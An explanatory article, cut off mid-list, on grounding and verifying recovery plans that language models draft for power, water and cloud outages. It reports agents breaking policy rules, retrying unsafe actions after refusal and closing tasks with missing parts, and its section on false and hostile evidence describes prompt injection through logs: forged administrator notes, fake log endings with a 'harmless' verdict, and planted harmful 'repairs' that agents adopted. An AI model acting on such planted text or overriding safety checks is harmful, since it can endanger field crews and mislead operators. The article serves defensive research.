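# Grounding and verifying incident recovery plans written by language models for critical infrastructure

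## What is a recovery plan, and what changes when a language model writes it?

Critical infrastructure means the power networks, waterworks, hospitals, transport systems and data networks that a society cannot do without for long. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) quotes the US legal definition of 2001, which covers systems whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. When part of such a system fails, for example because a transformer burns or an intruder locks the control servers, a recovery plan sets out what to switch back on, in which order, and when to stop or undo steps already taken. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now draft such a plan in seconds.

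Many of the decisions concern operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, rather than the office IT that handles email and invoices. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, lists industrial control, building automation and transport systems as examples. A pump controller in a waterworks is OT, and so is the software a control room uses to open a switch thirty kilometres away.

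### From playbook to plan

Operators prepare for failures with playbooks, which are response procedures that staff write and approve before any incident. When NIST (2016) announced its guide to recovering from cyberattacks, it called for a specific playbook for each possible kind of cybersecurity incident. Cloud engineers call the same documents runbooks. In *Why I Hate Our Playbooks*, Rees (2020) warns engineers against assuming that any playbook is complete, and adds that people who fear leaving something out write documents too long to maintain or to search in a hurry.

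No playbook can anticipate every combination of equipment state, contradictory readings, absent staff and outside suppliers, as *Large Language Models for Recovery Plan Generation in Internet-Connected Critical Infrastructures* (Gergov and a co-author, 2026), a review in *Future Internet*, points out. Response teams therefore spend much of an incident planning under time pressure, which involves adapting the playbook, reconciling the evidence and writing out a sequence of steps.

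The result of that work is a recovery plan, an ordered set of actions to restore service, with reasons, required approvals, completion checks, uncertainty flags and rollback conditions. For example, one step in an invented plan for a water works is "start standby pump P2". The reason is that pump P1 has tripped and the water tower holds only four hours' supply. The shift engineer must approve the step, and it is complete when the flow meter has shown 200 litres a second for ten minutes. An uncertainty flag records what is still unknown and what finding would change the step. Here, no one has confirmed that the downstream valve is open, and if it is shut the pump must stay off. A rollback condition is a measurable event that requires staff to undo the step or put the system in a stated safe condition. In this case, staff must stop the pump if the pressure passes 8 bar. Some steps cannot be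 undone, and staff can only offset their effects with a later step, called a compensating action. For example, once dirty water has entered the mains, staff can only flush and disinfect them.

A recovery plan covers what people do after an incident, over minutes in a control room or, as NIST observes of serious cyberattacks, over weeks or months. A diagnosis establishes what went wrong, and a correct diagnosis can still lead to a dangerous plan. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) separates the two into a Detect function, for finding and analysing possible attacks, and a Recover function, for restoring the affected assets and operations. An incident report describes what has already happened, for managers, regulators and insurers. Automatic control follows fixed logic and acts almost at once, without human deliberation. For example,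 a protective relay disconnects a faulty line, and a safety instrumented system, common in refineries and chemical plants, takes a process to a safe state once a reading crosses a preset threshold.

### What the model adds

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from very large collections of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. This lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write procedures. An agent is a model connected by software to tools that let it query a database, run a calculation or send a command. The planner is the language model and the surrounding software that together draft a recovery plan, and that software often does more than support the model.

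Chowdhury and Li (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, built a planner that restores power to customers after an outage on a simulated electricity network. It has five agents. One sets general preferences, one drafts several candidate plans, one chooses among them, one records how earlier actions turned out, and one writes the explanation for the operator. Ordinary code lists the actions possible at that moment and checks the physics. The possible actions are connecting a load, repairing a line, closing a tie switch (a normally open switch that links two circuits) and starting a local generator. The planner carries out only the first action of the chosen plan, then plans again. Chowdhury and Li chose this design because a model left to itself may propose invalid actions or ignore physical limits.

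*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes a similar split for a narrower task. When a utility cuts power to some lines to keep them from starting wildfires, the model proposes more lines to disconnect, and existing grid-analysis tools evaluate the proposal.

Operators want such help because the facts they need during an outage are spread across logs, maintenance tickets, manuals and drawings, which often use different names for the same pump. A language model can read all of these together and produce one sequence of steps with reasons. The need is greatest in security operations centres, where teams watch an organisation's computers for attacks. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feyzi and Atani, 2025) describes analysts with more alerts than they can read, and cites industry estimates of between 1.8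 and 4 million unfilled cybersecurity jobs worldwide. In power restoration, language models appeal more for their explanations. Mathematical optimisation can already compute good switching sequences, but Chowdhury and Li note that operators also need to know why one action is better than a feasible alternative. Gergov and the co-author sensibly argue that models help most where recovery consists of gathering knowledge and coordinating people, and least where safe action depends on a deterministic guarantee.

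When a language model writes the recovery plan, the review that an organisation once did over months has to happen during the outage. A playbook fits the incident only roughly, but colleagues have reviewed it and perhaps rehearsed it, and its text stays the same. A model's draft may fit the incident closely, but nobody has seen it before. Two requests a minute apart can also yield different plans, because developers usually build randomness into these models, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner bodies.

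Plans still need that review even when a model has a good record on routine cases. In *FLARE*, Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026) had five models restore a simulated power network after a fault, using measurements, customer calls and fault indicators that could be missing or wrong. They scored each attempt by the cost of the outage, weighted by type of customer, on a scale from 0 (as good as the best plan a computer search had found) to 1 (no better than doing nothing). Every model had a median score of 0, so at least half of its attempts matched the best known plan. But one attempt in twenty scored 0.81 or worse with the best model, and 1.00 with two of the others. The models were small (3 to 24 billion parameters) and far behind the strongest of late 2026, so the exact figures will not carry over. The pattern still matters to operators, because after a run of good drafts they have little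 reason to suspect that the next one is bad.

### Why a wrong action costs more than in office IT

A technician can restart a faulty office server, but NIST warns that restarting a component is usually unacceptable in OT, where many processes run continuously and staff must often schedule a stoppage days or weeks ahead. Protecting data is the first priority in office IT, whereas in OT human life comes first and the physical process second, because a wrong command can open a valve, energise a wire or stop a ventilation fan.

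Services also depend on one another, so disruption can outlast the fault that caused it. At 23:21 on 20 March 2025 a transformer at North Hyde substation in London tripped, and a second tripped shortly afterwards. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* by NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, confirms that the first had caught fire. According to the UK government's *NESO's North Hyde report*, more than 70,000 customers lost power and had it back within hours, but the closure of Heathrow Airport disrupted aviation for days. NESO traced the closure to the layout of Heathrow's internal network, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. The airport had three independent supply points, but losing any one of them would cut power to critical systems. The airport knew this and had a plan to reconfigure the network, which would take an estimated 10 to 12 hours. A planner that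 considered only the substation would have judged the recovery complete while Heathrow was still closed.

The right aim may be degraded operation rather than full restoration. A waterworks can run for a time with one treatment stage out of service, and a grid can supply a hospital while the streets around it have no power. Gergov and the co-author list the need to plan for degraded operation among the differences between infrastructure and office IT, along with old equipment, incomplete inventories, and authority shared by engineers, safety staff, contractors and regulators.

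Security and safety can also conflict. CISA and ASD's ACSC use "security" to mean the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and "safety" to mean physical safety. An analyst who finds malicious software on an office computer is right to disconnect it. If the infected machine is the controller that keeps the pressure steady in a reactor vessel, disconnecting it may be more dangerous than leaving it connected. NIST puts safety first: "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." A model that has learned good security advice can therefore give bad safety advice, and CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

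### How a plan can fail

A drafted plan can read well and still fail in at least six ways.

- It names the wrong asset. A model may invent a pump that does not exist, or confuse two real ones because the vendor's manual and the site drawings label them differently.
- It rests on a stale state. Last month's inventory lists a valve as open, someone has since closed it, and the plan follows the inventory. Gergov and the co-author stress that this can spoil a plan in which every statement has a source.
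- It misses a prerequisite. A controller may need a certain safety function running before anyone restarts it. A recovered server achieves nothing while the sensors that feed it have no working communications link.
- It breaks a rule, whether a physical limit, a safety procedure or a maintenance restriction. In the tests by Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, a software guard blocked 15,706 proposed actions. When they replayed these in the simulator, 15,142 of them (96.4%) would have violated a physical limit, most often by overloading equipment.
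- It offers no way back, either because the step has no rollback condition or because the planner has assumed that staff can reverse something they cannot.
- It comes too late. Two of the models in *FLARE* restored the same share of customers, 94.9%, but one scored better (0.082 against 0.111) because it reconnected the important loads sooner. Caution has a price as well: sending a crew to inspect a location used up 45 minutes of a four-hour exercise. Operators therefore need a fallback, a predetermined safe response for when no acceptable plan appears in time.

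Much of the research literature groups such errors under hallucination. A hallucinated action is a plausible proposed action that rests on something false or does not advance recovery. The term fits an invented pump well but a late plan badly, because every statement in a late plan may be true. An attacker could also cause several of these failures on purpose. Gergov and a co-author describe prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document or ticket that the model will later read.

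### A proposed remedy in six layers

Gergov and the co-author propose an arrangement they call the Grounded Recovery Planning Stack. It assigns the work around the model to six layers.

1. Operational context assembly collects the incident evidence, the state of the equipment, the priorities among services, their dependencies, and who holds which role.
2. Grounding and dependency fusion combines retrieved documents with structured equipment records and a map of what depends on what. Grounding means tying each statement and action in a plan to current, identifiable evidence about the system.
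3. Plan generation drafts one or more recovery sequences, with reasons and rollback logic.
4. Assurance gates carry out verification, which means checking a plan against stated rules or a model of the system before anyone acts on it. The rules include interlocks, devices or rules that block an action unless set conditions hold, and work permits, formal records that people are working on equipment, which must stay isolated until the permit is closed. The model of the system may be a digital twin, a simulation of a particular installation that its operators keep in step with its data. This layer also assesses uncertainty, which may lead to abstention, the planner's refusal to recommend an action when its evidence or confidence is too weak.
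5. Human authorization and orchestration routes the plan to the people entitled to approve it. It also preserves an audit trail, a record from which others can reconstruct what the planner read, proposed and did, and who approved it.
6. Post-incident learning feeds the outcome back into the runbooks, the document collection and the tests.

The language model drafts the plan in the third of six layers, and the proposal's main merit is showing how much has to surround the model. Gergov and the co-author call the design conceptual and "not a product architecture", and they built and tested nothing. Their work therefore doesn't show which layer prevents the most errors, or whether all six can finish within a short outage.

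Overall, they think operators can already benefit from copilots, assistants that draft and explain while people decide, provided that the copilots cite their evidence and keep records. They consider it premature to let a planner carry out recovery by itself. They expect read-only copilots first, then planners proven on test installations in one to three years, and limited execution under human supervision in three to five, but they call these dates indicative. They qualitatively rate the evidence as moderate for manufacturing and telecommunications, moderate on test installations for water, low to moderate for electricity, and low for transport and hospitals.

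The review surveyed work up to March 2026, and models have improved a good deal since. This only partly weakens its argument, because much of the argument concerns missing information. A more capable model may detect that two records disagree, but it cannot deduce a switch position that nobody recorded. Gergov and the co-author add that many failures people blame on language models come from incomplete runbooks, outdated inventories and ambiguous names that predate the model's use.

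### Two feeders without supply

The following incident on a small power network is invented. At 14:05 the transformer at substation A trips, meaning its protection disconnects it. Feeders F1 and F2, two circuits that carry power from the substation to customers, lose supply. Nearby substation B is still working and can take over customers through two switches that are now open. All loads are in megawatts (MW) and are assumed to be at unity power factor so that they can be compared directly with the transformer's rating.

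| Part of the network | MW | Situation at 14:05 |
|---|---|---|
| Substation B transformer | rated 22, carrying 11 | in service |
| F1, hospital section | 3 | no supply |
| F1, residential section | 5 | no supply; switch S8 can separate it from the hospital section |
| F2 | 6 | no supply; a crew is working on line L4, which is part of F2 |

Switch S7 connects F1 to substation B, and switch S9 connects F2 to it. The control room asks its planner, a language model, how to restore supply, and within seconds it returns the draft "close S7, then S9". On the network diagram, those two operations reconnect every customer who lost power at 14:05.

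## How is a plan tied to the actual state of the system?

Operators need to know the state of the network at 14:06, but the network diagram only shows how engineers built it. The draft "close S7, then S9" is correct according to the diagram but may not be correct for the current state. Before the planner can be useful, someone has to collect data on that state, judge how far to trust each piece, and pass it on in a form that software can check. Most of grounding is this kind of data work, and much of it happens before the model starts writing.

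### From raw evidence to a state record

Each kind of evidence can mislead in a different way. Telemetry consists of measurements from field devices, such as the load on a transformer. When a communications link fails, a display may keep showing the last value it received, so a frozen reading looks like a steady one. An alarm indicates that a value has crossed a limit or that a device has operated. One fault can set off dozens of alarms, and the first to arrive may not point to the cause. Topology, the map of how equipment is connected, shows the present layout only when combined with current switch positions. The asset inventory lists equipment and its ratings, but is accurate only as of its last update. Open work, meaning the permits for crews out on the equipment, is often recorded in a maintenance system that the control room does not run. The planner also needs to know who is on shift,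 who may approve switching, and which customers have priority.

Software can turn all this into a state record, a list of statements about the system, each with its source, its time and a judgement of its reliability. It first matches names, since "S9", "SW-009" and "F2 tie" may all be the same switch. It then records the time of each observation, which may be much earlier than the time the entry arrived. It also sets how long each fact can be relied on before it needs checking again. A load reading is out of date within a minute, while a transformer's rating may hold for years. Finally, it compares the statements and marks any conflicts. For the substation example, part of the record might look like this.

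| Statement | Source | Time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation A transformer is disconnected | relay alarm and breaker position | 14:05 | high: two independent signals agree |
| Substation B transformer carries 11 MW | load meter | 14:06, renewed every 10 seconds | high while the link works |
| Substation B transformer has a rating of 22 MW | asset inventory | March inspection | high: ratings rarely change |
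| S9 is open | switch sensor | 14:06 | medium: no second sensor |
| L4 permit is closed | maintenance database | 13:50 | in conflict with the control-room tag |
| L4 permit is open | control-room tag | hung at 09:10, still there at 14:06 | in conflict with the maintenance database |
| The hospital comes before homes | priority list | January | high: management approved it |
| The L4 crew's supervisor is on duty | staff roster | 07:00 | medium: nobody has phoned yet |

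The two permit entries contradict each other. A record that held only one entry per permit would have dropped one of them, and the planner would have had no sign of the conflict.

### Documents, graphs and live queries

A control room holds more text than a planner can read during an outage, so software has to select what the planner uses. The most common method is document retrieval, usually called retrieval-augmented generation. The software cuts manuals, runbooks and tickets into passages, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives the model the passages closest to the question. *Large Language Models for Recovery Plan Generation in Internet-Connected Critical Infrastructures* considers this the most credible design for the near term because staff can trace a recommendation back to a passage. The paper adds that the collection must cover procedures, incident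 evidence, the current state of equipment, and constraints such as approvals.

But similarity of meaning is a poor guide to physical connection. A search for "restore F2" will find the switching procedure for F2 but may well miss the permit for L4, which mentions neither F2 nor restoration.

Retrieval from a graph deals with that problem. The graph stores equipment as nodes and relations as links, so software can follow links from F2 to L4, then to the permit and the supervisor's name. It can find prerequisites the same way. Retrieval misses any link that nobody entered, and Gergov and a co-author observe that most organisations do not keep graphs that are complete and current enough. A graph without live data also cannot show whether S9 is open now.

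With live queries, the planner calls a tool that reads the current value from the control system. This prevents out-of-date readings for anything with a sensor, but no sensor detects whether people are working on a line. The planner also has to select the right values to query, and values read over a minute describe slightly different moments. A usable planner needs documents for procedures, a graph for dependencies, and live queries for whatever can change during the incident.

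*ICG-Restore* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines search by meaning with search by graph in a planner for restoring emergency communications after a disaster. Software first compiles the request, the network observations and the rules into a form with six slots: the goal, the priority objects, the budget, the time window, the service priorities and prohibitions, and the test for completion. It discards anything that doesn't fit a slot. This keeps noise out of the plan, but I would not discard such information in a control room, where a phone call may be the only evidence that a crew is still up a pole.

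The planner then searches two graphs, one of the damaged network and one of the available recovery actions with their preconditions, costs and risks. It ranks each candidate item *d* for a request *q* by a weighted sum:

Score(*q*, *d*) = β₁ · (similarity of meaning) + β₂ · (closeness in the graph) + β₃ · (consistency with budget, targets and time windows)

The model receives the top items and drafts the plan one stage at a time, using the earlier stages as context. Software then checks the draft and repairs it with the smallest edits that fix the problems. It first inserts missing prerequisites, then reorders stages, then adjusts resources and times, and replaces an action or target only if the other edits fail. A simulator ranks the remaining plans.

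Bai and colleagues tested this on simulated networks of 24, 40 and 60 nodes, with 400 cases per network and five runs per case. The model was gpt-oss:20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They compared the full planner with the same model prompted directly.

| Average over the three networks | Direct prompt | ICG-Restore | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of plans that met every constraint | 0.918 | 0.936 | 1.99% |
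| Coverage of critical targets | 0.250 | 0.347 | 38.87% |
| Overall recovery score | 0.341 | 0.425 | 24.56% |

The largest gain is the least convincing, because the formula that decides which targets count as critical also helps to rank what the planner retrieves, which gives the planner hints about the right targets. The recovery score is better evidence, although it comes from a simulator that the same team built. Cent-Restore, a much simpler method that uses no language model and repairs the most important components first, met every constraint in every case. On the 60-node network it scored 0.301 for recovery, against 0.313 for ICG-Restore, a gap smaller than the spread between ICG-Restore's own runs.

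On that same network, Bai and colleagues tested the planner with parts removed. The recovery score fell from 0.313 to 0.284 without graph retrieval, and to 0.272 without the six-slot form. Stating the task properly therefore mattered at least as much as the graph. In one of the five test conditions, observations arrived one or two stages late and with errors. This condition is the closest to a real control room, but Bai and colleagues give no separate result for it, so an operator can't tell from the gains how well the planner works with old data.

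### Keeping the record through a long incident

Responding to an incident may take dozens of steps, each of which changes the state of the system. A planner that relies on its conversation history can lose track of an early finding by the time it matters. *STAIR* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for cyberattacks by recording the incident as a graph. The nodes are machines, items such as files, and the defenders, and the links are the attacker's actions and the defenders' responses. Software derives each machine's identifier from its host name or network address, so new evidence about a machine is added to its existing node instead of creating a duplicate.

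At every step the model reads the graph and judges which of six stages still have unmet goals: containment, assessment, preservation of evidence, eviction of the intruder, hardening, and restoration. The planner works on the earliest unfinished stage, and returns to an earlier one if new evidence reopens it. It proposes a single action, software carries it out, and the result goes into the graph. Separate software runs the same checks before and after the action, such as whether a malicious process is still running and whether customers can still reach the service. It then labels the action effective, ineffective or high-risk. The model has no access to these checks, but it can consult a library of labelled actions from earlier practice incidents.

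Jiang and colleagues ran *STAIR* ten times on each of 14 new incidents in Docker containers, which are isolated software environments on ordinary computers. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and combines recovery (40%), suppression of the attack (30%), successful execution of actions (15%) and continuity of service (15%). *STAIR* averaged 0.95. The best alternative, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running on the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, averaged 0.86. In one incident, Claude Code deleted a file that the attack had created but left the upload path open, so repeating the attack restored the file. The path stayed marked as unresolved in *STAIR*'s graph, and the planner returned to it.

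The graph explains only part of the lead. Without the library of past actions, *STAIR* scored 0.83, lower than Claude Code, which had no such library. When Jiang and colleagues also replaced the graph with a text history, the score dropped to 0.69 and suppression of the attack fell from 0.93 to 0.53. A second test, in a simulated company network where attacks continued during the response, provides better evidence for the running state. *STAIR* had no library in that test, but its penalties were still 28.8% lower than Claude Code's on the same model.

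None of these tests included a physical plant. A graph also retains only what someone has found. In one run, *STAIR* blocked the attack completely but never audited the administrator privileges, because the model had not recognised that the incident required it.

A lasting record creates a risk that its entries will become outdated. *StateWise* (2026) describes a coding agent that remembers a branch of a software project as unprotected, although someone has since protected it, and is about to overwrite the branch. The paper proposes finding and correcting such premises before the agent acts, then planning again from the corrected state.

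### False and hostile evidence

Some entries are wrong from the start because meters drift and switch sensors stick. The usual protection is to compare readings that are physically related. For example, the load on substation B's transformer should equal the sum of the loads on the feeders it supplies, apart from small losses. If the transformer's meter shows 11 MW and the feeder meters add up to 14, at least one meter is wrong, and the planner should not count on 11 MW of spare capacity when there may be only 8. The comparison helps only if the readings are independent, because two screens that draw on the same meter will repeat the same error.

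People can also falsify evidence on purpose. Computer logs are an easy target because they record text that outsiders supply, such as the user name in a failed login. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted text in synthetic attack records and gave the records to gpt-4o-mini, an older small model. A blunt command to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack classified as harmless. A forged note from a security administrator succeeded 68% of the time when the model had no defence, and text that imitated the end of the log and then added a verdict of harmless distorted 96% of summaries. The strongest defence labelled log fields as untrusted data and restricted the model to fixed answers. It cut the average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%.

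An attacker can mislead a planner through its logs without giving it any command. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues caused errors whose log entries contained a false explanation of the fault and a harmful "repair". Agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 adopted the repair in 90% of 180 trials. The agents often added true details, such as the installed software version, which made the false diagnosis more credible to a human reviewer. Both models are old by late 2026, and GPT-4.1, the newer one, resisted somewhat better. The weakness is still a problem for recovery planning, because a planner looks for explanations and repairs in logs like these.

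Pasquini and colleagues remove text supplied by outsiders from the telemetry before the agent reads it, and report that this blocks the attacks without harming normal performance. It works because diagnosis seldom needs that text. In maintenance tickets, however, what a person wrote is the evidence, so removing it would take away information the agent needs.

Screening keeps the text but slows each request. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) put a filter that makes additional model calls around a security assistant. Detection of hostile inputs rose from 25.0% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless log lines, but the median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. A lighter first filter reduced the median time to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58.0%. A delay of 14 seconds is tolerable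 for one query per plan but burdensome for fifty.

Koutidis and colleagues therefore also limit what a deceived model can do. The model may choose only from a closed list of actions, such as blocking an address or stopping a process, and ordinary software checks the details and writes the command. They did not measure how well this works on operational technology. A closed list also does not rule out a permitted action aimed at the wrong target, since any reasonable list for a power network would include "close S9". *AutoPI* (2026) describes a growing view that defenders can contain planted instructions but are unlikely ever to eliminate them.

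The origin of each statement should therefore stay attached to it all the way to the plan. Pandey and Bhujang recommend this for log fields, and would let a model recommend doing nothing only if software can check the evidence for that recommendation. A control room could sensibly extend this by letting less trusted sources add restrictions but never remove them. A ticket that reads "crew still on L4" would then be enough to hold S9 open, but closing S9 would take more than a ticket that reads "L4 clear". An attacker could forge restrictions to prolong an outage, so the control room needs a quick way to confirm or dismiss them.

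### When a correct plan goes out of date

A plan based on true evidence can still be wrong by the time someone carries it out. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for language-model agents as a change that happens after the agent reads the state and before it acts on what it read. The state can change while the model is computing, as *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) shows for agents that operate web browsers. In a control room, human approval adds minutes to this delay.

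Amazon's cloud business, AWS, suffered a large outage of this kind on 19 and 20 October 2025. The fault was in ordinary automation that maintains DNS records, which map names to internet addresses, and no language model was involved. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one component, the DNS Planner, regularly produced a new plan that listed the servers for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Three independent copies of a second component, the DNS Enactor, applied the plans. Before an Enactor began applying a plan, it checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in place.

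That night one Enactor was unusually delayed. While it worked through its list, the Planner issued many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them. The delayed Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main regional entry and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its earlier check had been correct but was now out of date. The second Enactor, having finished, started a routine clean-up that deleted plans many generations old, including the one that had just gone live. As a result, DynamoDB's regional name had no addresses at 11:48 PM Pacific time. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply a new plan and engineers had to repair it by hand.

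AWS engineers identified the cause by 12:38 AM and restored the DNS records by 2:25 AM, but launches of new virtual servers were not fully back to normal until 1:50 PM. Some up-to-date readings were also misleading. Health checks failed on working equipment because new servers went into service before their network settings reached them, and automation removed working capacity until engineers turned that function off at 9:36 AM. AWS disabled the DNS Planner and Enactor worldwide while it prepared a fix.

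The Enactor went wrong by checking only once for a whole list of changes. A planner should have each step's preconditions checked again just before that step. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested how close the check has to be to the write, using sixteen computing operations such as restarting a job or granting access. When they forced a change between a separate check and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When the database checked and wrote in one indivisible operation, no writes were unsafe under the conditions it checked. When changes came at random moments, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe with the separate check, because few changes fell in the short gap. The gap is much longer when an engineer checks a screen and then phones a field crew.

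The choice of what the software compares also affects which actions it stops. A version number that rises with every edit is simple to check, but this check stopped 80% of the actions that were still safe after a harmless change. Checking the actual conditions stopped none of them. For S7, those conditions might be that the switch is still open, that substation B still has room, and that no permit covers F1. But the list of conditions can be incomplete, and this check missed all five hazards that Zheng and colleagues had left off the list, including an expired approval.

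Two further results come from tests of small language models. When the model had to supply the version number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes because some models copied the number wrongly, compared with none when the software kept the number. After a refusal, models tried the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases if they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data. That fell to 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and what the current value was.

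No software can make "check the line for people" and "close the switch" one indivisible operation. The practical substitute is a lock that anyone must hold before changing the condition. A work permit serves as this kind of lock for people. In one of Zheng and colleagues' database tests, rereading a condition failed in all 100 trials where another user was changing it at that moment, while a lock that both sides had to take failed in none.

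### Two records of one permit

A lock is of little use when the records disagree about who holds it. The maintenance database shows that the L4 permit closed at 13:50, but the tag in the control room still shows it as open. The crew may have left at 13:50 without anyone removing the tag. Or the crew may still be at work, because a clerk closed the wrong permit or entered the planned finishing time in advance.

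When the tag shows people working on L4 and the database shows the line as clear, the state record should list L4 as occupied, even if the database is usually right. If the database is wrong, closing S9 could put voltage on a line that people are touching and kill them. Trusting a wrong tag would only keep customers on F2 waiting for the minutes it takes to reach the supervisor.

An automatic rule that picks the newest entry would wrongly choose the database, because the tag dates from 09:10 and is older. A majority vote would also fail if the day's work schedule copies its status from the database, because the same mistake would count twice. A more capable model would not settle the conflict either, because neither record shows where the crew is.

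The crew's supervisor can find out which entry is correct, so the planner should keep both, hold S9 open, and ask the shift engineer to phone the supervisor. The supervisor must confirm that every crew member is clear of L4, along with their tools and any temporary earthing connections, and that nobody will go back without a new permit. The control room logs the supervisor's name and the time, corrects whichever record was wrong, and checks the permit status again immediately before anyone closes S9. If the supervisor does not answer, S9 stays open and someone drives out to the line.

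The conflict need not delay F1, because closing S7 does not energise L4. The draft now reads "close S7; hold S9 until the L4 supervisor confirms that the crew is clear", and closing S7 still has to pass its own checks.

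## How are safety and maintenance rules turned into checks?

The state record lists L4 as occupied, but the planner can still propose "close S9", as it did in the first draft. Under the permit rule, a line must stay dead until its work permit is closed. Engineers can write this rule into the prompt, the text that the language model receives before it answers, or program it into separate software that checks every proposed step and rejects any that break the rule.

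Putting a rule in the prompt makes a compliant plan more likely, but the model generates its answer probabilistically and can still propose a forbidden step such as "close S9". *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a planner for power networks that uses this approach, with a prompt telling the model to act as an expert operator and follow a ranked list of preferred actions. Separate software can enforce a rule, provided that commands can reach the equipment only through that software. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a design for transmission control rooms in which the model may choose tools from an approved list, fill in their inputs and explain the results, while deterministic software evaluates every constraint.

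He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, compared three ways of making an agent follow an airline's policy on cancellations and refunds, using 50 simulated airline bookings. With the policy only in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 18% of the tasks and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in 36%. When a second language model judged each action before it ran, GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell to 24%, but Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at 18%. Software that checked each action against formal rules brought both rates to zero. A judge that is itself a learned model is right only with some probability, as *Position* (2026) argues, so it will let some forbidden steps through. Newer models may well break fewer rules, but even a low rate is too high when a mistake could injure people.

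Separate checks also let engineers do part of the review in the months before an incident. They can write, debate and test the permit rule in advance, then apply it to every draft.

### The rules that operators already have

Operators' rules differ mainly in how much information software needs to apply them. An interlock needs the least information, because it compares one action with the state of a few devices. *NuHF Claw* (2026), on support for staff in nuclear control rooms, includes a shutdown procedure in which staff must check the relevant valves before starting the shutdown loop. A table lists each valve's expected position, which software can compare with sensor readings.

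Isolation and work permits are harder to turn into checks because they concern people. In China's power industry, a work ticket lists the safety measures for a job. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A knowledge graph and large language model based approach to security measure*, report that staff mostly fill it in by hand from experience, with inconsistent results, and use a language model to help draft the measures. For switching, a separate written order called an operation ticket lists the steps in sequence. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Robot Operation Ticket Intelligent Understanding and Execution System*, combined a language model that interprets these tickets with a Bayesian model, which estimates probabilities from evidence. The system understood 95.8% of tickets correctly, carried out 92.4% successfully and identified 94.5% of the risks, missing about one in eighteen.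 It is useful as a second check on a ticket, but an operator would still want a fixed rule that prevents a switch from being closed onto a line where people are working.

A check on an operating limit compares a predicted value with a threshold. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) uses two common limits, which require voltage to stay within 5% of its nominal value and each line to carry no more than 100% of its rating. Grid operators also require the network to survive the next single failure, a rule called N-1. An agent in *GridMind* (2025) tests this by simulating the loss of each transmission element in turn. A list of switch positions isn't enough to check these rules, so the checker has to use a power flow calculation.

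Engineers also have to write down which parts of the network the N-1 rule covers and which exceptions apply during restoration. If substation B takes over supplying the hospital through its only transformer, losing that transformer would black out the hospital again. Applied literally, the rule would forbid the transfer and leave the hospital without power, which is no safer.

Some rules for nuclear plants depend on time. Technical specifications, which are part of a US plant's operating licence, set limits on operation and give staff deadlines for acting when the plant falls outside them. Some operating limits also depend on the reactor's recent history. According to *Physics-Informed Unit Commitment Framework for Nuclear Reactors* (2025), a Westinghouse AP1000 reactor may typically drop from full power to half and return only once in 24 hours. A checker therefore needs the reactor's recent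 power history, as well as its present power level, to reject a second cycle within that period.

Another time condition is the maintenance window, the hours in which staff may work on a piece of equipment. In a smart-home test in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), an agent disabled a faulty air sensor while the window was open and the request was approved. It then closed the request with receipts for its actions but left out the source for the interlock rule, which the task also required. Meeting the other conditions could not make up for the missing source, so software has to test each condition separately.

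All these rules change. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues observe in *Power system operational reliability evaluation with retrieval-augmented generation enhanced large language model* that checking grid dispatch against regulations still depends heavily on the dispatchers' expertise. Hand-coded rules have reduced this dependence only partly, because someone has to recode a rule whenever the regulation changes.

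### A fixed vocabulary of actions

The simplest software constraint is a closed list of actions, like the one Koutidis and colleagues gave their security assistant. A typed action is an entry on such a list whose named fields accept only certain kinds of value. This format allows "close switch: S9" but rules out "close switch: soon" or a script the model wrote itself.

Limiting the actions a planner can propose can rule out a class of accidents. The planner in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* can only propose lines to open, up to a set number. Opening a line cannot energize a dead one, so that planner could not endanger the L4 crew even without a permit rule. A planner that restores supply needs riskier actions because it has to close switches.

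Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, built one for cloud applications that consist of many small services. Agents running on GPT-4, an old model by late 2026, can propose seven actions:

- restart a service
- drain traffic away from it
- restore the traffic
- cut off an unstable dependency
- limit the rate of requests
- add or remove capacity
- return to an earlier configuration

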